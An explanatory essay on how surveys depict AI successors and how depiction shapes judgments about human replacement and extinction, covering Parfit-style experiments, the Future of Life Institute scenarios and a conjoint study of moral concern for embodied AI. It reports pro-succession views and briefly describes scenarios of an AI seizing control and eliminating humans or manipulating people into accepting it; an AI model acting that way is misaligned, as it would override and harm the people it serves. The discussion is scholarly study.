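# How the depiction of AI successors in surveys affects judgments about replacement and human extinction

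## What surveys about AI successors ask

An AI successor is an artificial intelligence, or a population of them, that carries on civilisation after humans have died out or given up their place. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994, that machines taking over from people could be a desirable step in history, at least under certain conditions. Some technologists now say openly that they hope for it. Most other people have probably never had to form a view, so researchers have to ask them, roughly, whether it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place. A respondent's answer, such as "good", "bad" or "acceptable", is a *replacement judgment*.

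To answer a question about AI successors, respondents need some idea of what would replace humans. A survey's *depiction* of the successor is everything that tells or shows them what it is like, including pictures, labels and descriptions. If one group judges replacement more favorably than another because it saw a robot with a friendly face while the other read about software, the difference is a *depiction effect*. This effect may be large or negligible. Unless someone has measured it, newspaper readers can't tell how much a result such as "a third of the public would accept AI successors" depends on the depiction.

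### One question in three versions

Researchers usually pose questions about imaginary futures through a *vignette*, a short scenario that respondents read before they answer. Here is an invented one:

> It is the year 2500. No humans remain. Over many generations people chose to have fewer children, and the last of them died peacefully of old age. [*Successor sentence.*] Science, art and government go on.
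>
> How acceptable is it that these successors have taken humanity's place? (1 = completely unacceptable, 7 = completely acceptable)

Only the successor sentence changes:

| Version | Successor sentence |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | "Humanoid robots, with faces, hands and voices like those of people, now exist in their place." |
| Software without a body | "AI programs, which have no bodies and run on computers in data centres, now exist in their place." |
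| Abstract description | "Advanced AI now exists in their place." |

The robots and the programs differ in *embodiment*, meaning whether the AI has a physical body and how human that body looks. An *abstract description* like "advanced AI" leaves the successor's form open. This may not be neutral, because respondents can imagine a form of their own, and the researcher won't know which one.

The peaceful ending is also a design decision. If the machines in the vignette killed everyone, respondents might give a low rating because the killing horrified them rather than because they thought the machines were poor successors.

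### Extinction with a successor and without one

"Human extinction" has several meanings, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating it as a single event. The philosopher Torres (2023) distinguishes several of these meanings in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. *Terminal extinction* is the end of the human species, whether or not anything succeeds it. *Final extinction* is the end of the species with no successor. All three versions of the invented item describe terminal but not final extinction, because something succeeds humanity in each. Torres also describes *normative extinction*, in which successors exist but lack a quality they ought to have, most obviously consciousness.

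Most people say human extinction would be bad, but they may disagree about replacement by AI because they object to extinction for different reasons. Suppose two respondents both give extinction the lowest rating. One is thinking of all the happiness and discovery that would never happen, and her rating may well rise if she is told that conscious machines would go on being happy and discovering things. The other cares about the human species in particular, so the machines would not change his rating. Researchers need to ask about replacement, not only extinction, to distinguish these two views.

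Philosophers are divided in much the same way. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a debate in which many agree that extinction would be very bad but disagree about why. One possible reason is that the welfare of future lives would be lost. Several theorists add that the existence of humanity itself has value, such as "final" value, which is value for its own sake. Successors with good lives could make up for the lost welfare, but it is much harder to see how they could make up for the loss of humanity, unless we count them as part of it.

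The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. An AI built on Earth seems to fit that phrase, so under this definition a world of thriving machines might not count as an existential catastrophe even if every human were dead. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the value and extinction of humanity, finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means. Survey respondents are unlikely to agree either unless they are given a definition. One may read "the end of humanity" as the death of every human, and another as the end of a culture that robots could continue.

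Even a survey of philosophers needs to define extinction. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* discusses one such survey, whose author explains that most of it assumes terminal extinction. The answers therefore concern the end of the species and are little evidence of whether a successor would make it less bad. Replying to a religious objection, the author also concedes a tacit assumption that the world's religions are false. On the standard Christian account, humans have immortal souls and can't vanish as the dodo did. Many people in the general public would raise that objection, and some of them would be rating a scenario they think impossible.

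Replacement doesn't require extinction. Humans could hand over control of the world and live on at its margins, or they could turn into the successor. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that humans may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" unless they find a way to merge with it. He has also said he would love the most extreme version of a merger, in which people upload their brains to the cloud. Truthdig treats this future of "disembodied digital minds" as the extinction of the species, while an upload enthusiast would call it survival. People with these two views could reasonably interpret the same survey item about software without a body differently.

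### Who would welcome a successor

The best-known defenders of AI succession come from computing. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google cofounder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

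A small movement has since formed around the view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a symposium in New York in September 2025 on how to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that one would want it to take over. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether humanity was the best carrier. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he would be fine with human extinction. He reasoned that the machines had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them.

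The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, believes that few people think this way but that they sit "in stations of great influence". *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay by a critic, complains that a large fraction of the people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI. Both estimates are impressions of particular circles, and neither is based on a count. The claim in Vox that most people are "definitely not okay with it" is plausible, but it also rests on a journalist's judgement of the public mood rather than a count.

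Critics of AI succession object to different things. *Why I am not a successionist* favors a future in which actual human descendants spread across the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total welfare than machines could achieve. But it supports trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable. So a person may reject succession as a goal but accept it as a last resort. If a vignette doesn't say why the humans disappeared, its ratings will combine both attitudes.

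One way to put order into all this starts from a distinction that Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, draws between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Torres sorts views on the badness of extinction into three families:

- *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad. If people suffer or die early, that is terrible. If everyone freely decides against having children, there is nothing left to regret.
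- *Further-loss views* count the process as well, and then add what goes missing once humans are gone: future happiness, art, science, perhaps the only moral agents in the universe.
- *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, usually because of the suffering in human life or the damage humans do to nature. Most who hold them still condemn killing anyone to get there.

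People who hold different families of views should react differently to a change in depiction. On an equivalence view, the successor's looks shouldn't matter if the humans died out peacefully, though a menacing robot could make readers doubt that they did. On a further-loss view, the successor's nature matters because it affects whether art and happiness continue, and respondents may take the depiction as evidence of whether they will. For a pro-extinctionist, a successor able to suffer might bring back the suffering that extinction was supposed to end. A depiction effect therefore needn't be a mistake on the respondent's part. Whether it is depends on what the respondent values and what the depiction led them to believe.

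### Klara, AlphaZero and a cloud of nanobots

Philosophers seem unable to discuss succession without picturing the successor. The most detailed recent proposal, in Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), is about humanoid robots throughout.

Lavazza and Vilaça treat succession as a fallback. They argue that conscious, rational life has value, so humans should try to avoid extinction. But if a slow disaster such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, it would be better to save part of that value than none. They propose robots that learn to imitate particular people, including their posture, voice, memories and tastes, and others that copy no one in particular. They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for the robot Klara to replace her sick daughter.

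These robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a world of such robots would therefore keep only part of the value of the present one. They still see the robots as more than useful machines, because the robots might behave morally, even if not from moral motives, and might even bring sentient beings back by restarting biological life from its chemical components.

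*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the published commentary on the proposal, first objects on practical grounds that effort spent preparing successors might be better spent preventing extinction, and that a rogue superintelligence, if it were the cause of extinction, could plausibly interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça had anticipated the second objection, replying that a network of successors might stop the rogue system if it were ready in time. The commentary counters that a network able to do that should also be able to save the humans.

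The commentary's deeper objection concerns consciousness. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if the sleepwalker wrote a great novel. Similarly, in the commentary's view, a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would probably not have much value if each made great advances in its field but nobody was conscious of them. The commentary concludes that the case for successors would be far stronger if they were conscious.

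Both texts discuss successors without human-like consciousness, but they illustrate them differently. Lavazza and Vilaça use Klara, a robot who narrates her own story and gives up a component she needs for the sake of her friend. They note that readers of the novel get the impression that she is conscious. The commentary uses a sleepwalker and the chess engine AlphaZero. It is much easier to forget that consciousness is missing with Klara than with AlphaZero. The texts also differ in their arguments, so it is impossible to say whether the examples influenced the conclusions, but someone who read only one text would come away with a rather different feeling about the same kind of successor than someone who read only the other.

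Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog essay, goes further and pairs each verdict with a depiction of the AIs. In its optimistic story, they resemble R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, have hopes and dreams, argue about politics and build monuments. In its pessimistic story, the successor is an expanding cloud of nanobots that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The essay finds a future close to the optimistic story acceptable. It also lists factors that would matter to the decision, including consciousness, art and curiosity, whether the AIs exist as distinct individuals, and whether they take over by force. Having a body isn't on the list, but a robot is almost by definition a distinct individual, unlike a cloud of nanobots, so depicting the AIs as robots can imply individuality without mentioning it.

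### How an experiment would separate the picture from the rest

The two Astral Codex Ten stories differ in bodies, minds, culture and killing, so a preference for one of them doesn't show which difference caused it. Comparing two existing surveys has the same problem. If acceptance were higher in a survey with a robot on its cover page than in a survey about "advanced AI", the cause might be the robot, the year, the country or the wording of the scale.

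*Random assignment* removes most of these rival explanations. A computer randomly chooses which version of the vignette each respondent reads. With enough respondents, the groups resemble each other in age, politics, religion, fondness for science fiction and everything else, including unmeasured traits. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the version they read. Random assignment doesn't show which aspect of the version mattered, however. Readers of the robot version may have responded to the body itself, or to a mind they supposed was inside it.

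Psychologists call that supposition *mind perception*, the extent to which people credit something with experience, such as feeling pain, and with agency, such as making plans. They measure it by asking people to rate, for instance, how much a robot can suffer. These ratings measure only what people believe about the machine, not whether it has an inner life. Mind perception is likely to matter a good deal for judgments about replacement, since the disagreement over Klara and AlphaZero was almost entirely about experience.

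The size of an effect also needs a common unit, because one team will use a 7-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100. Most experiments report the *standardised effect size*, written *d*:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average answers in the two groups, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within the groups. Suppose the humanoid version of the invented item averages 3.3, the software version averages 2.9, and *s* is 1.6. Then *d* = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

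A *d* of 0.25 is a small difference. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the robot version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the software version about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the version had no effect. Both averages in the example are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so readers of the robot version still found replacement unacceptable on average, though somewhat less so than readers of the software version.

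### The missing experiment

Web searches up to October 2026 found no published study that randomly varied the successor's embodiment and measured judgments about replacement, though they could have missed a study listed only in a specialist database. Without direct evidence, any figure for how much showing a humanoid robot changes acceptance of human replacement would be a guess.

Existing studies cover only related questions. Some researchers have asked people how bad human extinction would be, often without mentioning a successor. Others have measured people's moral concern for AIs, or how threatening they find robots of different shapes. Survey methodologists have studied how question wording affects answers, mostly on unrelated topics.

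The AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) covers a closely related topic but does not address AI successors. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) uses its data from 3,500 people in the United States, which it presents as the first nationally representative data on sentient AI. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* uses the 2021 and 2023 waves, in which 2,401 respondents imagined a future where sentient AI is widespread and made six forecasts about it, including whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AIs cruelly or campaign for their rights. Mind perception correlated with the answers to all six, which is a good reason to measure it in a study of successors. But respondents were predicting what will happen, rather than judging what should happen, in a world where humans are still in charge of AIs. The survey also did not randomly assign them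 to see more or less mind in a machine, so it cannot show that mind perception caused their answers.

Findings on threat require the same caution. A person may dislike the idea of living next door to a humanoid robot but still prefer it to a data centre as a successor if humans had to be replaced.

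## Deciding whether respondents judge deaths, extinction or replacement

A researcher who asks only "Would it be acceptable for advanced AI to replace humanity?" would get the same "no" from people with different objections. One respondent might picture machines shooting people in the streets. Another might picture no violence but suspect that a handful of companies would make the decision for everybody else. A third might object even if every human had agreed, because she wants there to be humans.

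The item leaves at least five things open: how humans come to an end, whether anyone kills them, whether they consented, what follows, and how good that future is. These can vary independently. For example, a virus that made everyone infertile would end humanity without killing anyone, but nobody would have consented to it. People could also consent to extinction by freely choosing to stop having children, without agreeing that AI should inherit the planet.

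A survey designer who wants to know whether the successor's appearance matters first has to specify what happens to the humans. Suppose half the respondents see a picture of a tall metal robot and half read about software, and the text doesn't say what happened to the humans. Some of those who see the robot will imagine an army, while those who read about software may be more inclined to imagine a slow handover. If the robot gets lower ratings, the reason could be the imagined army, and respondents might have accepted the same robot after a peaceful ending. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the depictions themselves lead the two groups to imagine different endings.

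Questions about AI risk often combine different outcomes too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, adapted an item that asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could leave everyone alive. The item mentions AI only as the cause of the disaster and leaves respondents to decide whether any AI carries on civilisation afterwards.

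Of all the features of an extinction scenario, the deaths are the most likely to dominate respondents' judgments, although they can't be all that is bad about extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people are going to die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them. When respondents answer an item about replacement, they are in effect judging whether those others could be machines.

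### The step from 80 to 100 per cent

The best evidence on how people weigh deaths against extinction comes from experiments based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from peace to 99 per cent, because only extinction ends humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

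Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first checked whether people consider extinction bad. Of 183 Americans asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78 per cent chose "bad". The average rating was 5.6 on a scale from 1 (definitely not bad) to 7 (definitely bad).

In the main experiments, respondents compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers changed Parfit's version slightly. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own, did not mention nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify the cause, and lowered 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible.

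Respondents first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100 per cent worst then said which was the greater difference in badness, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues say that respondents find extinction *uniquely bad* if they pick the second difference. Fewer people die in the step from 80 to 100 per cent than in the first step, but humanity ends.

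A computer randomly assigned each member of the public to one of five versions:

- **Control.** The three outcomes as above, with no further comment.
- **Zebras.** The catastrophe kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to dwell less on the victims if these were animals, and they chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect humans.
- **Sterilisation.** The catastrophe leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
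- **Reminder.** The deaths are the same as in the control version, but the text asks respondents to consider the long-term consequences. It adds that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members and go on to a long future, whereas extinction would leave it with none.
- **Utopia.** If humanity survives, it lives on for a very long time in a future better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. This also holds after the 80 per cent catastrophe, once humanity has recovered. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture disappears with them.

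The researchers ran all five versions with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They ran only the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited these 71 people through social media groups about existential risk and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The table gives the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

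| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not run | not run |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not run | not run |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not run | not run |
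| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them, but most people share his own view once the text describes a wonderful future. Among the public, nearly all the differences from the control version are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The exception is sterilisation in the American sample, where the 10-percentage-point gap narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.059). In Britain, the same change of wording made a difference of 23 points.

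The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and the share excluded differed between versions. In Britain, it was 22 per cent of those who read the reminder and 13 per cent of those who read about utopia. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people left after these exclusions may not be. As a rough check, dividing by everyone who read each version gives British figures of 19 per cent for the control version, 67 per cent for utopia, and between 38 and 40 per cent for the other three. The main pattern remains, but the apparent ranking of the zebra, sterilisation and reminder versions disappears.

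Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims by default and neglect the long-term consequences. I would state the claim about neglect slightly more cautiously.

The reminder put "the long-term consequences" in bold, which some respondents may have taken as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

### What the versions imply for a flourishing successor

None of these respondents read about a successor, so the experiments measured judgments about extinction, not replacement. They are still useful for writing a replacement item, because each version changes something the item's writer also has to decide.

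Respondents compared the relative size of two steps, so the sterilisation result doesn't show that they find worldwide infertility worse than the death of everyone. When the catastrophe kills nobody, the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent is much less horrible, and the loss of humanity's future becomes a larger part of what respondents are judging. A peaceful ending in a vignette about AI successors should have a similar effect. Respondents will probably rate the whole scenario as less bad, and their ratings will depend more on what they think of the successor. The American result was weaker, so the shift may not be large. The experiment also didn't test an ending that people chose, because the catastrophe made them sterile without their consent.

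The reminder complicates comparisons between a future with successors and one without them. A text about AI successors has to mention what happens after humans are gone. If the comparison text stops at the last human death, only one group is prompted to think about the long term, and a prompt of that kind moved the British answers by 27 points. Both texts should therefore describe the later future in about the same number of words, even if one describes an empty planet.

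In the utopia version, extinction means that no humans will ever live again, that an extremely happy future never happens, and that all knowledge and culture disappear. Flourishing AI successors could make up for the last two losses, if they can be happy, but not for the first. The high figures for utopia therefore don't show how much difference a successor would make.

A conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, gives a hint that many people mind the end of humanity itself. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a long future with fewer people alive at a time and a short one with more, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years or a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. People preferred the longer future, which suggests that they care about humanity continuing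 and not only about total happiness. But both futures were human, so the study can't show whether people care about humanity in particular. Someone might prefer the longer future because it gives a civilisation more time to develop, and a civilisation of machines would have that time as well.

Designers also need to say how large and how happy the successor population is. Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that people prefer populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. "Flourishing AI successors" could mean a thousand blissful machines or a trillion moderately contented ones, and the preference for total welfare could favor the trillion while the preference for average welfare favors the thousand. In the first survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better human future found extinction worse (a correlation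 of 0.51). If a vignette doesn't say what future humanity would otherwise have had, optimists and pessimists will compare the successors with very different futures.

The experiment could be extended to replacement by adding a fourth outcome, in which everyone dies and flourishing AI successors carry on. Respondents would say whether the difference between no catastrophe and this outcome is greater than the difference between this outcome and extinction with nothing afterwards. If most said yes, they would be judging that successors make up for less than half of what is lost. Some respondents would presumably rank the successors below an empty planet. The researcher should keep these respondents' answers in the analysis because they are clear judgments about replacement.

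Schubert, in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable. Small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but he suspects the effects may be especially large here, because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. Most people have probably thought even less about AI successors. If adding a single paragraph about the future can change results by 20 points or more, a ten-point difference between a version with robots and one with software would be unremarkable.

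### The catastrophe that people have in mind

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. The earlier yes-or-no question had no middle option. In a US sample of 185 people in 2022, 69 per cent said bad, 6 or 7 per cent good and 25 per cent neither. In a Chinese sample of 143 people in 2023, the figures were 70, 9 and 21 per cent. In a second US sample, of 251 people in 2024, they were 66, 7 and 27 per cent.

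The samples were small and came from online panels, and 59 of the 202 people recruited in China failed an attention check, so the close agreement between the countries may be partly luck. Still, about two thirds said "bad" each time. The "neither" answers are harder to interpret. Some of these respondents may not care, while others may think extinction is bad only if the process is bad, and have imagined a process that hurts nobody.

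The second US survey clearly defined extinction as meaning that "no human being will ever live anymore", which rules out a reading on which humanity survives as a culture or a set of values. But the surveys included no questions about successors, so a respondent who answered "bad" could have been imagining either a lifeless planet or one full of active machines.

Coleman and colleagues asked what respondents had assumed about the extinction. According to their supplementary results, most assumed a catastrophe that involved a great deal of suffering and killed everyone alive. They were split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. People considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they thought both were bad.

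So when a survey says only "extinction", most people assume a catastrophe and judge that. Many would probably make the same assumption about "replaced by AI" and imagine that the AI killed everyone. Some of the studies by Coleman and colleagues listed advanced AI among the possible causes of extinction, next to nuclear war, an asteroid and an engineered pandemic. That is sensible in a survey about risk, but a researcher who put such a list before a question about AI successors would be presenting the successor as a possible killer.

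The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly also show why the item's parts need to be separated. One was that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress, a loss that a successor could at least partly prevent. Another was that it would cause pain to those dying, which depends on how extinction happens, not on who comes next. The third was a duty to protect future generations. Respondents were not asked whether they would count machines as a future generation, so it is unclear whether successors could satisfy that duty.

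Another of their results bears on whether to ask about replacement alone or against an alternative. Asked about it alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Likewise, if a replacement item doesn't name the alternative, researchers can't tell which respondents would accept AI successors only as a last resort.

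### Descendants and conquerors

A 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, came closer to asking about succession. It accompanied Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures with or without superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 participants. They said which of the twelve futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious.

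Two of the futures summarized in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) end with AIs in place of humans. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but allow them a "graceful exit", and people come to see the AIs much as proud parents see a child who achieves more than they did. In "Conquerors", an AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand.

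If more people preferred Descendants, that wouldn't show that they accept a worthy successor and reject an unworthy one, because the scenarios differ in nearly everything. The conquerors get rid of humans, while the descendants apparently don't. The descendants are also compared to children, which is itself a flattering depiction. Even consent is unclear, because Conn's summary has the AIs "making us view them" as worthy descendants, which could mean that they earn our admiration or manipulate us into it. Neither summary specifies whether the AIs have bodies or feelings.

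Two other futures on the list would make useful comparisons. In "Self-destruction", humanity wipes itself out by other means before anyone builds superintelligence, so no AI succeeds it. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals, so humans have lost their place but are not extinct. If respondents preferred "Descendants" to "Self-destruction", it might be because they think a successor is better than none, but the graceful exit in "Descendants" could explain the preference just as well.

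The format also limits what the answers can show, because respondents could choose among several futures in which humans live on happily. Someone who picked one of these might find Descendants acceptable as a second choice, so a low share for Descendants wouldn't show that most people reject succession. Tegmark published the results as charts to be updated as more people answered, so they are a running tally of a web audience rather than a fixed estimate of public opinion.

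The respondents were also self-selected. They had come across a page about superintelligence and a book on the subject, and were interested enough to answer. A sample of nearly 15,000 makes chance errors small, but it doesn't make the respondents representative of other people. The control question in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues gives an idea of how much it can matter who is asked. With identical wording, 23 per cent of the British public found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 86 per cent of the people the researchers had recruited because they cared about existential risk. Visitors to the institute's site were probably less unusual than that second group, but nobody knows by how much.

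### Taking a vague item apart

Researchers can turn the item at the start of this section, "Would it be acceptable for advanced AI to replace humanity?", into a small experiment. Each respondent reads one description of how humans ended and one of what followed. Either nature or humans themselves cause the ending, so that the AI is not responsible for it.

There are three endings:

- **Chosen.** "Everyone decided, without pressure from anyone, to have no more children. The last people died of old age about a century later."
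- **Infertility.** "A natural virus left everyone unable to have children. The last people died of old age about a century later."
- **Death.** "A natural virus killed everyone within a month."

The chosen and infertility endings have the same length, last deaths and result, but differ in whether people wanted that result. Comparing the infertility ending with the death ending shows how early deaths affect judgments, though the speed of extinction unavoidably changes too. The chosen ending is the weak point because it is hard to believe that eight billion people would all agree. Saying that "nearly everyone" agreed would be more realistic, but respondents would then wonder what happened to the rest.

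One of two sentences about the aftermath follows:

- **No successor.** "Nobody took their place. For millions of years there will be plants and animals on Earth, but no science, art or government."
- **AI successor.** "AI systems took their place, as people had long ago agreed they should. For millions of years they will carry on science, art and government, and live in peace."

Both sentences mention the distant future, so both groups are reminded of it. The words "as people had long ago agreed they should" establish that people consented to the successor, which is separate from whether they consented to the ending. A researcher interested in consent to the successor could run another version in which people had never agreed to it.

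Everyone then answers the same three questions on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), with 4 as neither:

1. How good or bad was the way in which humanity came to an end?
2. How good or bad is it that no human will ever live again?
3. How good or bad is this future as a whole, from the end of humanity onwards?

Respondents who read about AI systems answer one more question: "Is it better or worse that AI systems took humanity's place than if nobody had?" This is the most direct measure of the replacement judgment, and it specifies the alternative, in which nobody takes humanity's place.

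Here are some invented averages for the question about the future as a whole:

| Ending | No successor | AI successor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Infertility | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Death | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, a successor raises the future's rating by 0.8 points if people chose to end humanity, but by almost nothing if a virus killed them. That might reflect a real difference in values or a *floor effect*, in which ratings in the bottom row are so close to 1 that they have little room to vary. A researcher who used only the death ending could conclude that people don't care what comes after humanity. If they then swapped a humanoid robot for a computer program and found no difference, they could wrongly conclude that appearance doesn't matter either.

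The vague item would have hidden these differences. Its average could have been anywhere between 1.4 and 3.7, depending on which ending most respondents imagined.

Six groups are expensive, and a study that also varies the successor's appearance needs more groups. A researcher with a small budget could use a single ending, preferably one in which nobody dies early, and report that the result applies only to that ending. Every version would then use the same sentences about how humans died out and what they had agreed to, but would replace "AI systems" with a robot with a face, a machine without a face, or a program with no body.

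## Choosing between a human-like body, a robot body and no body

After specifying how humans died out and what they agreed to, a researcher still has to decide what the successors look like. Giving them human bodies could make respondents judge replacement more or less favorably.

Respondents who see an AI with a face and hands may suppose that it is someone who could enjoy the future or be wronged in it. A planet full of such beings seems more valuable than a planet full of servers, so replacement becomes easier to accept. This is the *concern route*. But the same face may also unsettle respondents, or make them feel that people are less special if a machine can pass for one, so replacement becomes harder to accept. This is the *threat route*.

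Psychologists have found both concern for robots and a sense of threat from them, but never in an experiment that asked about replacement. Studies of the two reactions also mostly use different robots and different questions, so researchers can't subtract one effect from the other to estimate the net effect on judgments about replacement.

### How much a body adds to moral concern

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, measured the first step of the concern route. They asked 1,163 people in the United States to compare "artificial beings", defined as intelligent entities built by humans, such as robots, virtual copies of human brains or problem-solving programs. In each of 13 rounds, respondents read descriptions of two beings side by side and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

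In this *conjoint experiment*, respondents judged whole packages of features. A computer put the packages together at random, so the researchers could work out afterwards how much each feature affected the judgments. There were 11 features: body, autonomy, intelligence, complexity of the program, cooperation with humans, damage avoidance, expressing emotions, recognising emotions, use of human language, acting on moral judgments, and purpose in society. The body could be human-like, robot-like or absent. Most other features had three levels, "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". To keep the tables readable, each respondent saw only seven of the 11 features.

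In one task, both beings were highly autonomous and somewhat intelligent. Being 1 had a robot-like body, cooperated to a great extent, ran a somewhat complex program, made no moral judgments and was a subject of scientific experiments. Being 2 had a human-like body, cooperated somewhat, ran a simple program, made some moral judgments and provided companionship. One answer reveals little about the effect of the body, because the beings also differ in many other ways. But these other differences average out over the 30,238 descriptions that respondents evaluated.

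The result for each feature is an *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For a human-like body it is

$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{human-like body}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{no body})$$

where *P* is the probability that respondents choose a being as the one more wrong to harm, and all the other features vary at random in both terms. It is an average because it runs over all respondents and all the combinations of other features they saw. These are some of the estimates:

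| Feature | Compared with | AMCE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-like body | No physical body | 0.066 | 0.046 to 0.086 |
| Human-like body | No physical body | 0.159 | 0.135 to 0.184 |
| Autonomy, to a great extent | Not at all | 0.106 | 0.084 to 0.128 |
| Cooperation, to a great extent | Not at all | 0.176 | 0.153 to 0.198 |
| Emotion expression, to a great extent | Not at all | 0.221 | 0.198 to 0.244 |
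| Moral judgment, to a great extent | Not at all | 0.237 | 0.213 to 0.261 |

Compared with having no body, a human-like body raised a being's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points, and a robot-like body raised it by about 7. Respondents choose one being from every pair, so the average chance is 50 per cent. That puts the chances at roughly 42 or 43 per cent for a being without a body, 49 for one with a robot-like body and 58 for one with a human-like body. The step from a robot-like to a human-like body, about 9 points, was larger than the step from no body to a robot-like one.

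The estimates also allow a rough forecast for the task above. Being 2 gains 0.093 for its more human body, 0.113 for its moral judgments and 0.082 for its purpose, and loses 0.077 for cooperating less and 0.055 for its simpler program. Its net lead is 0.156, so if the effects are additive, respondents would choose Being 2 about two times in three.

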